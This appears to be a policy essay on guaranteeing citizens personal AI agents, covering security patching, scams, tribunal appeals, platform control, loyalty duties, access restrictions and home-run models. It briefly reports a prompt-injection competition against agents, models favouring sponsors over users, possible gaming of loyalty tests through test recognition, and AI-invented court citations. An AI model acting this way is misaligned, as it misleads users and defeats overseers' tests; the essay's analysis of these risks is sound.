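Word of the flaws leaked on October 20, but the first attempts to exploit them had come on October 17, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). Governments and companies around the world took websites offline on October 21 (Scribner, 2026, *Black October*). At the end of the month, Whittaker (2026) concluded in *PHP had a rough week for security* that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. Irei (2026) later asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. It may have, but it is hard to tell whether the response prevented mass hacks or the danger was overstated.

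So far this is encouraging for Buterin. Defenders used AI to find the flaws and repaired them before criminals did widespread damage, and a server with a complete fix is safe from those flaws no matter who attacks it. However, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP fixed seven more critical flaws in November, one of which resulted from an incomplete repair in October.

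The website of the tenant's landlord may hold her bank details and a scan of her passport. Her agent could have updated her own laptop within minutes, but it could not update his server. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may never get the fix. Another analysis identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, and at least 758,000 of them had versions so old that the PHP project no longer repairs them. Legally requiring companies to keep their software up to date would protect her from this better than any agent could.

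Access to the best tools was also limited. PHP's security team uses Daybreak Red, an OpenAI system open only to approved defenders. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, adds that the team got access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos mostly through connections at Alpha-Omega, an organisation that funds open-source security. PHP could get this kind of help because it matters to so many companies. A volunteer who maintains a booking system for forty village halls probably couldn't, and a guaranteed allowance of AI might do more for him than for the average citizen.

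A public agent would most likely run on an open-weight model. These models trail closed ones by about three months in general, but by more on cyber tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated in October 2026 that the best of them matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, measured a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

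This gap also holds back criminals who depend on open-weight models. If a frontier model finds a flaw in January and the repair takes 71 days, as with PHP, most users could be safe by the end of March, while criminals without frontier access might not find the flaw until July. The lag protects people only if frontier developers look for flaws, report them, and get the repairs to users. It also almost disappears once a repair becomes public, because attackers can study the repair. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a test in which an open-weight model produced working attacks from published repairs to the Firefox browser before users had received them, for about $1,000 each. Automatic updates are the answer to this, and an agent would protect its user by keeping all their devices up to date.

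Spreading capable open-weight models therefore helps both sides. Lambert (2026) asked himself *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after the October disclosures, which he took as the point when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise.

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced a discovery that fits Buterin's hopes less well. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when, and they are keeping their methods secret. According to their statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics.

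The remedy is again a threshold, because once a bank has switched to the new standards, those particular weaknesses no longer matter, however much compute an attacker has. But thousands of banks, browser makers, hospitals and website owners have to switch, and individuals can do little except install the updates. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own switch to take several years, but now plan to finish it in the first half of 2027. If open-weight models match this ability within the same six or seven months, which is far from certain, slower organisations could still be vulnerable.

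For part of 2026, two companies and one government knew about weaknesses that affected almost everybody else. They seem to have acted responsibly, but the public's protection depended on their decision to report what they had found. A guaranteed agent would not have helped until somebody told it what to install. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the same two companies and more than 100 others had warned in August of a "limited window" to strengthen defences.

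### Scams and persuasion

A personal agent can help more against fraud, because scammers usually approach the victim directly. Suppose the tenant gets an email that appears to come from the letting office and gives new bank details for the rent. If her agent judges the email by its wording, it is in a contest with whatever wrote it. If it calls the number on her lease to check, it doesn't matter how convincing the email is. A good agent would turn contests into threshold tasks like this wherever it could.

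In 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues tested how well AI could write and detect phishing emails, which try to get people to click on a harmful link. They sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. Of those who got a generic email, 12% clicked, compared with 54% of those who got emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself. Emails by human experts also got 54%. But when asked to judge emails, the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised well over 90% of the phishing attempts and raised few false alarms.

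Such a filter would greatly reduce the number of scams that reach the tenant if scammers sent no more emails than before. They would probably send more, since AI also makes each email cheaper to produce. If her filter stops 95% of scams and scammers send twenty times as many, the same number reach her as before she had the filter. The filter is still worth having, because without it she would receive twenty times as many.

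AI that only gives advice has a weaker record than filters, which act before the user reads anything. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), Matthew DeVerna and colleagues showed people news headlines with or without a model's verdict on them. The model identified about 90% of the false headlines, but this didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when the model wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when the model was unsure about them. An AI that checks messages for scams and often answers "I'm not certain" could likewise make users more likely to believe a scam.

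Longer conversations seem to work better. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had more than 2,000 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave evidence against it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This partly answers Yudkowsky's question, since an AI can evidently talk some people out of false beliefs. But the participants had agreed to the conversation, while someone taken in by a romance scam may well switch her agent off.

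Persuasion is also one of the few contests for which there is evidence about how much resources help. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. A model trained with ten times as much compute shifted opinions by only about 1.6 percentage points more. That suggests a low *r*, at least for compute, which would help people whose agents run on smaller models. Additional training for persuasiveness made a larger difference, and it also made the models less accurate. So neither a company trying to manipulate people nor an agent protecting them would need the biggest model. The study didn't test manipulative models against protective ones, and its models dated from 2025 or earlier.

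Attackers can also target the agent instead of its user, with text that tricks it into breaking its instructions. In a public competition that Andy Zou and colleagues held in 2025, people tried this 1.8 million times on 22 AI agents and succeeded more than 60,000 times, or about 3% of the time. An attacker with a 3% chance each time has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. More capable models weren't much more resistant. A government therefore couldn't rely on a stronger model to make the guaranteed agent safe, and might do better to require the agent to ask its user before taking certain actions, such as sending money to a new account.

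Some of the most useful protection doesn't involve a personal agent. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people who are tricked into sending money to scammers, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. A tenant who falls for a scam email can usually get her money back, and the banks have a reason to prevent these scams. If the state instead gave everyone an agent and treated any remaining losses as the user's fault, many people would be less safe than they are now.

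### Appeals and court filings

When an insurer refuses to pay for treatment, the patient's main weakness is usually that she doesn't appeal. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that insurers on the US government's insurance marketplace denied 19% of in-network claims in 2023, or about 73 million. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of these denials, but insurers reversed 44% of those appealed.

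These numbers suggest that a cheap agent could help a lot. If patients appealed 10% of denials and won only a quarter of the time, because the extra cases were weaker, they would still win 1.8 million appeals, more than five times the most they could have won in 2023. They are unlikely to appeal all 73 million denials, because some are correct and others are too small to bother with. Start-ups already sell AI-written appeals. One, Claimable, has reported winning about 80% of its appeals, though it chooses which kinds of case to take and its customers care enough to pay.

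Complaints about banks provide better evidence. Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and Jiwoong Shin analysed more than a million complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from 2015 to 2024, using detection software to identify those written with AI. These complaints were more likely to get the consumer some relief. The researchers used statistical methods to separate the effect of AI from differences between people who used it and people who didn't. In experiments, AI also made complaints clearer and more persuasive. But detection software makes mistakes, and most of the data come from a period when few people used AI this way. The advantage might fade once every complaint is well written.

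Simple software can be enough when the rules are clear. By 2016 a chatbot called DoNotPay, which asked drivers a few questions and produced a letter, had reportedly helped them overturn 160,000 of the 250,000 parking tickets it had handled in London and New York. The same company later advertised a "robot lawyer" for much harder work. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and in 2024 DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. Contesting a parking ticket is close to a threshold task because the outcome can depend on a simple fact, such as whether a sign was visible, while the outcome of a lawsuit also depends on how the opponent responds.

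Most of the evidence on AI use by people who go to court without a lawyer consists of single cases. NBC News reported in 2025 that Lynn White, a tenant in California, got her eviction overturned with help from ChatGPT and another AI tool, and avoided tens of thousands of dollars in penalties and back rent. But by the end of 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed hundreds of cases in which somebody had given a court quotations or precedents invented by an AI, and many of those people had no lawyer. Newer models invent less, and checking whether a cited case exists is a threshold task that any decent agent should manage.

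Research on human legal help gives an idea of what such an agent could achieve. James Greiner, Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak and Jonathan Hennessy ran two randomised trials with tenants facing eviction in Massachusetts. All the tenants got some help with their paperwork, and a random half were also offered a lawyer for the whole case. In one court, about two thirds of those offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with one third of the others. In the other, a specialised housing court, the offer made no clear difference.

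The results fit the idea that *r* depends on the forum, though the trials were small and the two courts and sets of lawyers differed in several ways. If the judge herself asks about the leak and the repair notices, a tenant with a well-organised file may do about as well as one with an excellent advocate. If the judge waits for each side to make its case, the tenant needs somebody who can respond to the landlord's lawyer on the spot, which most courts won't let an AI do. Reforming the procedure could lower *r* for everyone and might cost less than better agents.

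### When both sides have agents

If both sides in a contest get ten times the resources, the formula gives each the same chance of winning as before. Their added agents cancel each other out, but both sides still pay for them. This cancellation doesn't happen in threshold tasks, because the landlord can't make an unlawful deposit lawful by buying a better model.

When agents make filing easy, tribunals have more cases to process. Suppose a tribunal can decide 1,000 cases a month, and agents raise the number it receives from 900 to 1,500. The backlog then grows by 500 a month, and after a year a new case has to wait six months for the 6,000 ahead of it. Delay favours whoever benefits from the present situation, such as a tenant who keeps paying the old rent until the decision. A tenant with a leaking ceiling has to live with the leak while she waits, even if her agent has prepared a perfect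 case.

Daubois writes that AI has made security reports much easier to write, and that PHP's security team gets far more of them than it used to. Between July and mid-October 2026, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 other reports because they were duplicates, couldn't be reproduced, or didn't describe vulnerabilities. Ruling out a false report takes about as long as confirming a true one. The team now uses AI to sort the reports, although a person still makes every decision, and it still has a backlog. *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* (Barron, 2026) announced an additional developer to help with the influx.

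As volume grows, visible effort also becomes less informative, just as officials can no longer take a letter as a sign of strong feeling. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied applications on the freelancing site Freelancer.com in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025). Before language models, employers could learn something about applicants from a carefully tailored application, and were willing to pay more for those who wrote one. Afterwards they could learn much less. Galdin and Silbert estimate that in a market without this signal, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. An insurer may similarly have treated a long, well-argued appeal as a warning that the patient would go to a regulator next, but it has no reason to do so if everyone's agent writes one.

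Evidence that is hard to fake stays useful. PHP's team accepts AI-written reports only if the sender has first reproduced the problem, which is easy if the problem is real. A tribunal could likewise ask tenants for dated photographs, the landlord's repair log and proof of payment, and spend little time on their written arguments. That would suit a guaranteed agent, which can collect records even if it can't out-argue anyone.

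Institutions may also respond in less friendly ways, such as automating refusals. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had used software to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. If an insurer handled appeals the same way, its agent and the patient's could exchange letters indefinitely without changing the decision. A better agent would only get the patient refused faster unless she had a legal right to an independent review that binds the insurer, as most American patients do.

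Another solution is to charge people to bring claims. Britain introduced fees of up to £1,200 for employment tribunals in 2013, and claims fell by about two thirds. Ministers had hoped to discourage weak claims, but the share that succeeded went down. The Supreme Court struck down the fees in 2017 because they kept people from justice. If such fees came back, a worker with a free AI agent from the state might be unable to afford to bring a claim with it.

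Filing many claims at once can also give customers leverage when the institution pays for each case. Many American companies require customers to take disputes to private arbitration instead of court, and the company pays most of the fees. Lawyers used software to sign up customers in large numbers, and Amazon faced more than 75,000 claims, which could have cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees before anyone had won. In 2021 it dropped its arbitration requirement. The tactic is now weaker because companies have rewritten their contracts so that such claims are handled in small batches, and arbitration providers have changed their fees for mass cases.

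The tenant and her forty neighbours with leaks are in a similar position. If the landlord has to pay the tribunal's costs for every case he loses, forty claims that their agents prepared in an afternoon give him a good reason to fix the leaks. But if each tenant has to pay £200 to be heard, most of those claims will never be filed.

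## Who controls the agent a person is given

Even if the tribunal hears the tenant for free, her agent can prepare her claim only if it is running that day and working in her interest. The company that hosts the agent can change or suspend it, and may earn money by influencing its recommendations. Websites can block it, and the developer of the best model may not let her use that model. She could avoid some of these problems by running a model on her own computer, if she could afford a powerful enough one.

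### Dots and Muse

Meta and OpenAI each launched a personal agent in September 2026, probably the closest thing yet to what a government might guarantee. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents Muse as a secure, private agent for everyone. Muse can read its user's email, book travel, fill in forms, negotiate and pay with her card (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*). It keeps working after she closes the app and makes suggestions she hasn't asked for. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Dots also browse the web, send emails and make purchases. These tasks require access to the user's emails, logins and calendars, among other things (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*). An agent with that much access can be very useful to its user, but it can also do a lot of damage if somebody else directs it.

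Muse has a free version and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, and Meta says it contains no advertising. OpenAI announced a $500 plan alongside Dots, according to *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026). It at first limited Dots to people who paid at least $100 a month, then extended them to its $20 plan on December 2. ChatGPT's consumer head, Adam Fry, has called the agents' abilities "compute-heavy", and OpenAI reportedly expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year. Meta earns almost all its money from advertising. Both companies therefore have reasons to raise prices, run the agents more cheaply or find other ways to earn from them.

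### The company that runs it

OpenAI has already made Dots cheaper to run. At launch, Dots used GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's top model. In November, the company introduced a system that sends tasks to models that need less compute. One of the newer models, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks in LifeVal, OpenAI's own test of how well agents do things like book classes and order groceries.

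Cheaper models helped OpenAI offer Dots to more people, so a public scheme might welcome them too. But a cheaper model can be just as good at ordering groceries and worse at spotting a harmful clause in a lease. The tenant probably wouldn't notice, just as the people with the weaker agent in Anthropic's office market didn't notice they had done worse. Sharp and colleagues point out that users of a hosted model avoid the cost and trouble of running it, but may have little control over updates.

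The terms of service give the company more direct control. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks terms of service, the terms OpenAI has applied to individual users since January 2026 let it modify, suspend or terminate accounts. Under these terms, OpenAI gives 30 days' notice of important changes, and anyone who keeps using the service accepts them. A tenants' union that built its own app inside ChatGPT would have even less security, because OpenAI's developer terms let the company remove any such app at any time for any reason.

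Suspension does more harm when the agent also stores its user's records. Muse keeps each person's agent and data on a virtual machine, a separate simulated computer in a data centre. This separation protects the tenant from other users, but if Meta suspended her account in the week of her hearing, she could lose both her agent and her case file. British and EU data protection law gives her a right to transfer the personal data she provided, but regulators have interpreted this right as excluding what a company infers from that data. She could take her photographs of the leak to another provider, but probably not the agent's estimate of how much she would pay to avoid moving.

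Regulators can improve the terms. Before Muse launched in Britain on November 24, the Competition and Markets Authority spent several weeks in talks with Meta. The CMA (2026) reports that Meta then changed its terms to make them fairer to consumers. The regulator expects suppliers to explain an agent's risks, let people easily control how much it does without asking, and avoid surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. In Britain an unfair term doesn't bind the consumer. A term that lets a company end the contract without reasonable notice may well be unfair, but the company can still end the contract if it gives notice.

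A guarantee would need stronger rules, and utilities offer a precedent. Altman has compared AI to water and electricity, and since 1999 the law in England and Wales has barred water companies from cutting off households that don't pay. A similar law for agents could require the company to give reasons for a suspension, keep the agent running until an independent body has heard an appeal, and hand over the user's files whatever the outcome. Unlike the water law, it would need an exception for people who use their agents to commit fraud. Without rules like these, the tenant would depend on the company's goodwill even if the company never suspended anyone, which is what Pettit means by domination.

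### Whose interests the agent serves

A company can also keep the agent running and influence what it does. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar warn about "platform agents", which are controlled by the companies that dominate search, communication and commerce, or by companies trying to unseat them. They expect these agents to deepen surveillance, make it harder for users to switch and entrench the companies behind them. An agent that reads the tenant's email and pays her bills has access to information that a search engine may not, such as what she earns, whom she owes and how desperate she is to stay in her flat. This information makes the agent more valuable to anyone who wants to sell her something.

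Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar want people to have agent advocates, which their users control, instead of platform agents. They think this will require public access to compute and to capable models that the platforms don't own, open standards for interoperability and safety, and regulation that stops platforms from shutting out competitors. By this standard, a government that paid for everyone's Muse subscription would guarantee each citizen a platform agent rather than an agent advocate.

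There is little direct evidence so far about how personal agents steer their users. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants*, describes a file of shopping instructions that Profound, a company that sells software for tracking how AI agents treat brands, reports extracting from Muse in September. Under these instructions, Muse's first priority is saving the shopper money, but it is also "imperative" that the top five products come from well-known merchants. Muse must also discard anything priced far below the usual range and check no more than three shops on the open web. Such rules might protect shoppers from scams, but they also mean that Muse won't show a cheap kettle from an unknown shop to someone who would have taken a chance on it.

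Muse also searches Meta's own product catalogue. In 50 test requests, Profound found that the catalogue typically supplied about 95% of the candidate products, but usually only two of the six Muse displayed. That is fewer than one would expect if Meta were simply promoting its own listings. However, shoppers can pay within the chat only for products in the catalogue, which makes those products easier to buy and gives merchants a reason to join. Profound used one account and one kind of product, and it calls the study exploratory.

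*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), by Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro, suggests how much a provider could steer people if it tried. In the experiment, about 2,000 people chose an e-book using either an ordinary search engine or an AI model. Unknown to them, the researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book about 22% of the time with the search engine and 61% of the time when the AI model tried to persuade them. Most didn't notice the persuasion, and labelling the books as sponsored made no significant difference. People may be more careful when choosing a flat than an e-book, but they would also have more reason to ask their agent for advice.

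Meta promises to keep what people tell Muse away from its advertising systems. Constantin observes that this is only a policy for now, because Meta has not yet released a planned version that would prevent the company from seeing inside a user's workspace. Under OpenAI's privacy policy, according to ConductAtlas, the company may receive data about what users of its cheaper plans, Free and Go, buy from advertisers.

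A basic guaranteed agent would probably resemble these cheap plans, so a government would have to decide whether to pay enough to keep it free of advertising. Facebook took in more than $200 per user in the United States and Canada in 2023, almost all of it from advertisers. That is close to the yearly cost of a $20 monthly subscription, and an agent that buys things for its user might be worth more to advertisers than a social network.

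### What a duty of loyalty would require

The law has long dealt with human agents who have interests of their own. An estate agent who sells your house may not secretly take money from the buyer, buy the house herself through a cousin, or reveal the lowest price you would accept. If she does, she may have to give up her profit even if you lost nothing. You can waive such a restriction, but only after she has told you everything relevant to your decision.

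Nobody can sue a piece of software, so the duty would have to fall on the company that supplies the agent. It would bar the company from taking a commission for recommending a particular flat, selling what the tenant's messages reveal about her budget, or making her agent less persistent because her landlord is a big customer. Consumer law requires much less, because a supplier can still design a product mainly for its own benefit if it describes the product honestly and offers fair terms.

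Courts won't necessarily find a duty of loyalty without a statute. British car dealers used to arrange loans for their customers and take commissions from the lenders, often without making this clear. In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court held that the dealers had owed their customers no duty of loyalty, because they were plainly selling cars in their own interest. (It did find one loan unfair, partly because the commission made up 55% of the total charge for credit.) A company that offers a free agent could similarly argue that everybody knows it is acting in its own commercial interest.

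If companies could avoid the duty by asking for consent, they would probably put the request in terms that few people read. Salvi and colleagues' finding about labels suggests that even clear disclosure may not help much. Banning some conflicts of interest outright, including paid recommendations, would be safer for a guaranteed agent.

Banning a company from serving both sides of a dispute would be harder. A human lawyer may not act for both landlord and tenant, but only a few companies make the best models, so both sides will often use the same company. A strict rule could leave the tenant without a good agent because her landlord had signed up first. The law could instead let a company serve both if it kept their information separate and favoured neither.

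To test for loyalty, a regulator would have to distinguish an agent that serves its maker from one that is merely bad at its job. It could give an agent pairs of tasks that are identical except that the supplier gains from one of the options in one version. For each task, the user's loss is the value to her of the best available option minus the value of the one the agent chose. Then

cost of disloyalty = average loss when the supplier has a stake − average loss when it has none

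Suppose an agent's choices cost its user an average of $6 when its maker has nothing to gain, and $9 when some of the products pay its maker a commission. The extra $3 is due to disloyalty, and the rest is due to incompetence. The test can also detect small biases. If two products are equally good, an impartial agent should choose the one that pays a commission about half the time. In 1,000 trials, chance would rarely move that share by more than about 3 percentage points, so an agent that chose it 58% of the time would almost certainly be biased.

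Addison Wu, Ryan Liu and colleagues ran a similar test in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), giving models instructions that set a company's interests against the user's. Most of the models put the company first in at least some situations. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, recommended a sponsored product 83% of the time even though it cost almost twice as much. The models were following the researchers' instructions, so the results show that a provider could make an agent act this way, but they aren't evidence that any provider does.

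Companies might also cheat on the test. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them, and AI models are increasingly good at recognising tests. A regulator would do better to send its requests from ordinary-looking accounts at unpredictable times. It would also do better to have a legal right to inspect the agent's instructions, so that nobody would have to rely on a marketing company to find out what Muse's instructions contain.

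### Websites that turn the agent away

Even a perfectly loyal agent needs access to websites that others control. Meta's Muse can buy from any store on Shopify, a platform for online shops, but Amazon has blocked it (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta Muse partners with Shopify and gets blocked by Amazon*).

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can shop for its user, complaining among other things that Comet disguised its agent as an ordinary customer. In March 2026 a federal judge provisionally barred the agent from the parts of Amazon's site that require a login, on the grounds that it needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. An appeals court lifted that ban on August 4. The court thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in breach of hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity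 AI Bot*. In the court's view, the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the judges' concern that a ban would "impair consumer choice".

The appeals court left its ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint, alleging that Perplexity had told the court something its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The case continues, for now without a ban.

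The appeal was about whether Amazon could use a hacking law against Perplexity and didn't oblige Amazon to let agents in, so Amazon could still block Muse a few weeks later. Amazon has some good reasons to be wary, since a faulty or hijacked agent can place thousands of bad orders. It also sells advertising that an agent may ignore, and it has its own shopping agents, one of which buys from other companies' websites. Meta has both faced such restrictions and imposed them. It changed WhatsApp's business terms to keep out rival AI chatbots from January 2026, and Italy's competition authority ordered it to suspend the change.

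In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Kolt, Lazar and four co-authors propose principles for such disputes. People who may use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent they have authorised, much as they may choose their own browser. Websites should disclose which agents they block and why, and agents should identify themselves. A website should restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm, and only as far as necessary. This test allows restrictions that prevent fraud or server overload, but not those that protect a company's competitive position. They argue that protecting advertising revenue may not be a good reason either, because people are already free to use ad blockers.

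Suppose the landlord's repair portal blocks all agents "for security". Under these principles, he would have to show what the risk was and why a milder measure, such as an hourly message limit, wouldn't deal with it. If he couldn't, the tenant's agent could report the leak and download the repair history, both of which she may do herself.

The paper addresses the objection that agents are expensive for websites. It mentions platforms' reports that an agent can cause 20 times as much traffic as a person making the same request, and suggests that agents could make small payments for access. That might be reasonable for a newspaper, but if a tenant had to pay to report a leak through her agent, the fee would give her landlord another way to discourage complaints.

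Few existing rules require websites to admit agents. American competition law does not generally require companies to help their rivals, and the paper found only unfinished efforts in Congress, including a draft "AI AGENT Act" that Senator Mark Warner released on June 29, 2026. The paper suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could already act against companies that advertise open access but secretly block agents.

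The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further by requiring the largest platforms to give users, and third parties they authorise, continuous access to the data those users generate. An Amazon customer in France could therefore have her agent retrieve her order history, but the rule on data doesn't entitle the agent to place an order. The law also covers only a handful of very large companies, so even if the tenant lived in France, it wouldn't apply to her landlord.

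Banking has the rule closest to what an advocate agent needs. Since 2018, European and British banks have had to let licensed services view a customer's account and make payments from it if the customer agrees. A bank may refuse only if it has objective grounds to suspect fraud or unauthorised access, and it must report the refusal to the regulator. More than 15 million people and businesses in Britain used such services by 2025. A legislature could extend the same duty to insurers, government offices and landlords above a certain size, because people can't switch away from them as easily as they can from a shop.

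### When developers restrict their strongest models

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A government could therefore buy Fable for every citizen, but not Mythos, whatever its budget.

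There is a good safety argument for this. A model that finds a weakness in a hospital's computers can help someone repair it or break in, and the two requests may look identical. And if even one person in a million would use such a model to try to cause mass harm, giving it to eight billion people would equip 8,000 such people. Even Krier, who wants agents to settle most conflicts by bargaining, would have the state forbid some uses of them.

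The tenant loses nothing in most disputes with her landlord, who can't get Mythos either. But Anthropic withholds Mythos's abilities from some customers and not others. By contrast, when OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns (TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026)), every customer had to wait. With Mythos, a bank's security team may get abilities that the bank's customers don't. Those customers benefit if the team uses the abilities to protect their accounts, but they have to trust the team to do so.

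People without an institution behind them, such as the volunteer with the village halls' booking system, are the most likely to lose out. If residents ask about toxins to find out whether a factory's emissions are harming their children, a safeguard may wrongly flag their questions as something worse, while the factory can hire an approved laboratory.

Anthropic decides who qualifies, which gives a private company a say in who can investigate whom. Restricting access for safety means somebody has to check applicants, but the developer doesn't have to do it alone. A regulator could publish the criteria, hear appeals and make sure consumer groups and public-interest laboratories can apply. A guarantee could then give everyone the best model that is safe for general release, and let vetted organisations do the riskier work on the public's behalf. Access would still be unequal, but it would depend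 on a risk assessment that others could challenge rather than on ability to pay.

### Running a model at home

If the tenant runs an open-weight model on her own machine, no company can suspend it, insert advertising or quietly replace it with a cheaper one. She can also change it, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1. The original R1 avoided questions that the Chinese government considers sensitive, such as those about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, and in February 2025 Perplexity released a version retrained to answer them.

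The best open-weight models are now quite close to the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores how far they trailed the best publicly available closed models. The leading open-weight model on December 3, 2026, was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, which was about three months behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap is wider on cyber tasks, and developers also have stronger closed models they haven't released.

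But the best open-weight models don't fit on an ordinary computer. To run at a useful speed, a model needs to keep its parameters in fast memory:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter / 8

Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Even compressed to 4 bits per parameter, it takes up about 500 gigabytes. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory could hold about 3% of that. The model uses only a small fraction of its parameters to produce each token, but the next token may use different ones, so all of them have to be quickly accessible.

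A server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, which is just enough, and costs well over $200,000. At $2.50 per chip-hour, it would rent for about $14,600 a month. A thousand tenants sharing one, perhaps through a cooperative, would each pay about $15 a month. They would depend on the server's owner, but this is less of a problem with an open-weight model, because tenants who were thrown out could run the same model on another owner's server the next day, provided they had kept copies of their data.

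In August 2025 Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on a single high-end gaming graphics card matched the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier. Their example of such a card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory and cost $1,999 at launch, not including the rest of the computer. They warned that the real gap may be larger, because developers often tune small models to do well on benchmarks. The estimate is more than a year old, but if the gap is still similar, a tenant with such a card could run roughly what the leading companies sold a year ago. That would be enough to check her deposit or organise her evidence, but it would put her at a clear disadvantage in negotiating against a current model. A tenant with an ordinary laptop would be further behind.

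She would also have to install the model, update it and protect it from attackers, work a provider would otherwise do. And an agent on her own computer would still need access to her landlord's portal.

The hardware people would need to run their own agents is getting more expensive. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of the world's memory capacity. The data centres that run people's agents are thus bidding up the price of the memory people would need to run agents themselves. In a forecast that Android Authority reported on December 3, 2026, IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise by about 29% in 2026, and shipments of phones and PCs each to fall by about 14%. It expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025. Many of the people a guaranteed agent is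 meant to help own phones in this price range, and if they can't replace them, they may have trouble using even a free hosted agent.

Some American states have considered a "right to compute", and Montana passed the first such law in 2025. It lets the state restrict people's lawful use of their own computing resources only where this is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. The law would make it hard for Montana to ban people from running open-weight models at home, which helps anyone who doesn't trust the government or the large AI companies. But it doesn't give anybody a computer or require websites to admit their agents. It protects people in proportion to what they own, so a company with a data centre could probably use it to challenge regulation, while a tenant with a ten-year-old laptop would be protected only in running what that laptop can handle.

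## What people gain when they are given access

Few people will own a computer that can run a leading AI model, so a guaranteed agent would probably be a subscription that somebody else pays for. Governments and companies already give away many such subscriptions. Researchers have also run trials that gave an AI tool to only some people, to check whether it changed anything in their lives.

Evidence that people had gained capacity would include higher earnings, a successful benefit claim, a business still open a year later or a skill that lasts after the subscription ends. Hours of use and satisfaction show only that people like the product. That has some value, but it is weak evidence of greater capacity, since people in Anthropic's office market were about as happy with the weaker agent as with the stronger one. Time saved may or may not increase capacity, depending on how people use it.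 If an agent saves the tenant five hours a week, she might spend them fighting her rent increase or watching television.

### Free AI on a national scale

By late 2026, the largest offers with reasonably clear terms were these:

| Country | What people get | Who qualifies | For how long | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malta | ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Personal | Anyone aged 14 or over who finishes a course | 1 year | OpenAI or Microsoft |
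| Estonia | A learning app based on ChatGPT; ChatGPT and Gemini for teachers | Upper secondary schools | Since 2025, no fixed end | OpenAI and Google |
| India | ChatGPT Go | People on ChatGPT's free plan who signed up | 1 year | OpenAI |
| India | Perplexity Pro | Customers of the phone company Airtel | 1 year | Perplexity |
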